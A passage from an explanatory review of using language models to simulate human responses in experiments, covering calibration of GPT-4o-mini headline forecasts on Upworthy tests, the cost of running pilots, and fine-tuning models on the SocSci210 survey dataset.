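The clinic can partly test surrogacy by holding back some of its old data and checking whether the converted predictions are right on average in each arm. If they aren't, surrogacy doesn't hold, provided the clinic fitted the conversion well. But a pass is little evidence that surrogacy will hold for a new kind of treatment. In an artificial example, Persson and colleagues fitted the conversion to two old treatments that satisfied surrogacy. They then applied it to a new treatment that worked partly through a route the surrogate missed, and the estimate was about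 a fifth too low.

They also applied the method to headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They chose 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't, and averaged ten GPT-4o-mini forecasts of each headline's click rate. The table shows the effect of using a question.

| Estimate | Clicks per 100,000 views | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
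| Real readers | −116 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | −45 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −56 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −72 | 62% |
| Random forest | −79 | 68% |

Tree-based methods can learn a curved relationship between forecasts and real clicks. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap, because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But the estimates are still about a third too small, and given the sampling error, the true shortfall could be much larger. The test also favored these methods, since the calibration data came from the same website and included other question headlines.

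The uncorrected forecasts understate the effect, whereas simulated effects in survey experiments and in Amazon's tests were too large. Persson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to random noise in the model's answers. Noise of this kind flattens a line fitted to the answers, but it doesn't shrink the difference between two averages, so it doesn't explain the uncorrected figure. GPT-4o-mini must have underestimated the effect, possibly because it was forecasting a rate for typical readers and not simulating a reader's decision to click. The prompt also gave 0.80 percent as a sample answer, which may have pulled the forecasts for both headlines towards that number.

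No single correction factor works for every simulation. Halving simulated effects, a correction learned from survey experiments, would have reduced the Upworthy estimate from 39 percent of the real effect to about 19 percent.

Old experiments can't guarantee a conversion for a new treatment, so a company may still want to run a pilot. Persson and colleagues compare the pilot's cost with the expected loss from a wrong decision. Suppose a health system with 100,000 patients would lose $1 per patient by adopting the wrong reminder, and a pilot costs $5 per participant. A pilot with 1,000 patients would cost $5,000, so it is worth running if it lowers the chance of the wrong choice by more than 5 percentage points. The case for a pilot is stronger when the new treatment is less like the old ones, which is also when simulation would have saved the most.

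### Training a model on past experiments

Researchers can also fine-tune the model on past experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American survey experiments. They trained two open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. Fine-tuning is a repair in Hullman and colleagues' terms, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will predict a new experiment accurately.

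Their main measure is how far, on average, the simulated answers within each condition would have to move to reproduce the distribution of human answers. This distance is given here in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Distance from human answers | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 20.3 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 20.5 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on the responses | 15.1 | 69.5% |
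| Qwen2.5-14B trained on contrasts between people | 18.1 | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 72.9% |
| Human answers, resampled | 12.5 | – |

Training a small model on the human responses reduced the distance between its answer distributions and the human ones by 26 percent, making it a closer match than GPT-4o. Before training, though, the model matched the human distributions no better than an even spread of answers would. Training also made it less accurate at predicting individuals' answers, partly because a model that reproduces the full range of human answers misses more often than one that stays near the middle.

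These gains are for responses within a condition, and Kolluri and colleagues don't report how accurately the trained models estimate treatment effects. They argue that matching distributions matters most because every statistical test depends on them. A perfect match in both arms would give the right effect, but a distance of 15 points in each arm would allow an error of up to 30 points in the effect, and many real effects are only 2 or 3 points.

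The largest gain came from training Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the conditions and having it predict the rest. This cut the distance between its predictions and the human answers by 71 percent, from 21.9 to 6.3 points, compared with 9.0 for resampled human answers. But this result has the same weakness, because the training data often included answers to the same question under other conditions of the same experiment. Most treatments change answers only slightly, so a model could score very well by repeating those answers, which amounts to predicting that the new treatment has no effect.

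Training on experiments can improve predictions of treatment effects as well as responses, as it did for Chiron, but researchers have to measure the effects to know whether it has. The best training also depends on how the model will be used. Simulating a population calls for a model that reproduces the spread of answers, while prediction-powered inference needs one that predicts which people will give higher answers. The version of Qwen trained on contrasts between people may therefore be the better choice for prediction-powered inference, even though its answers look less like a human sample.
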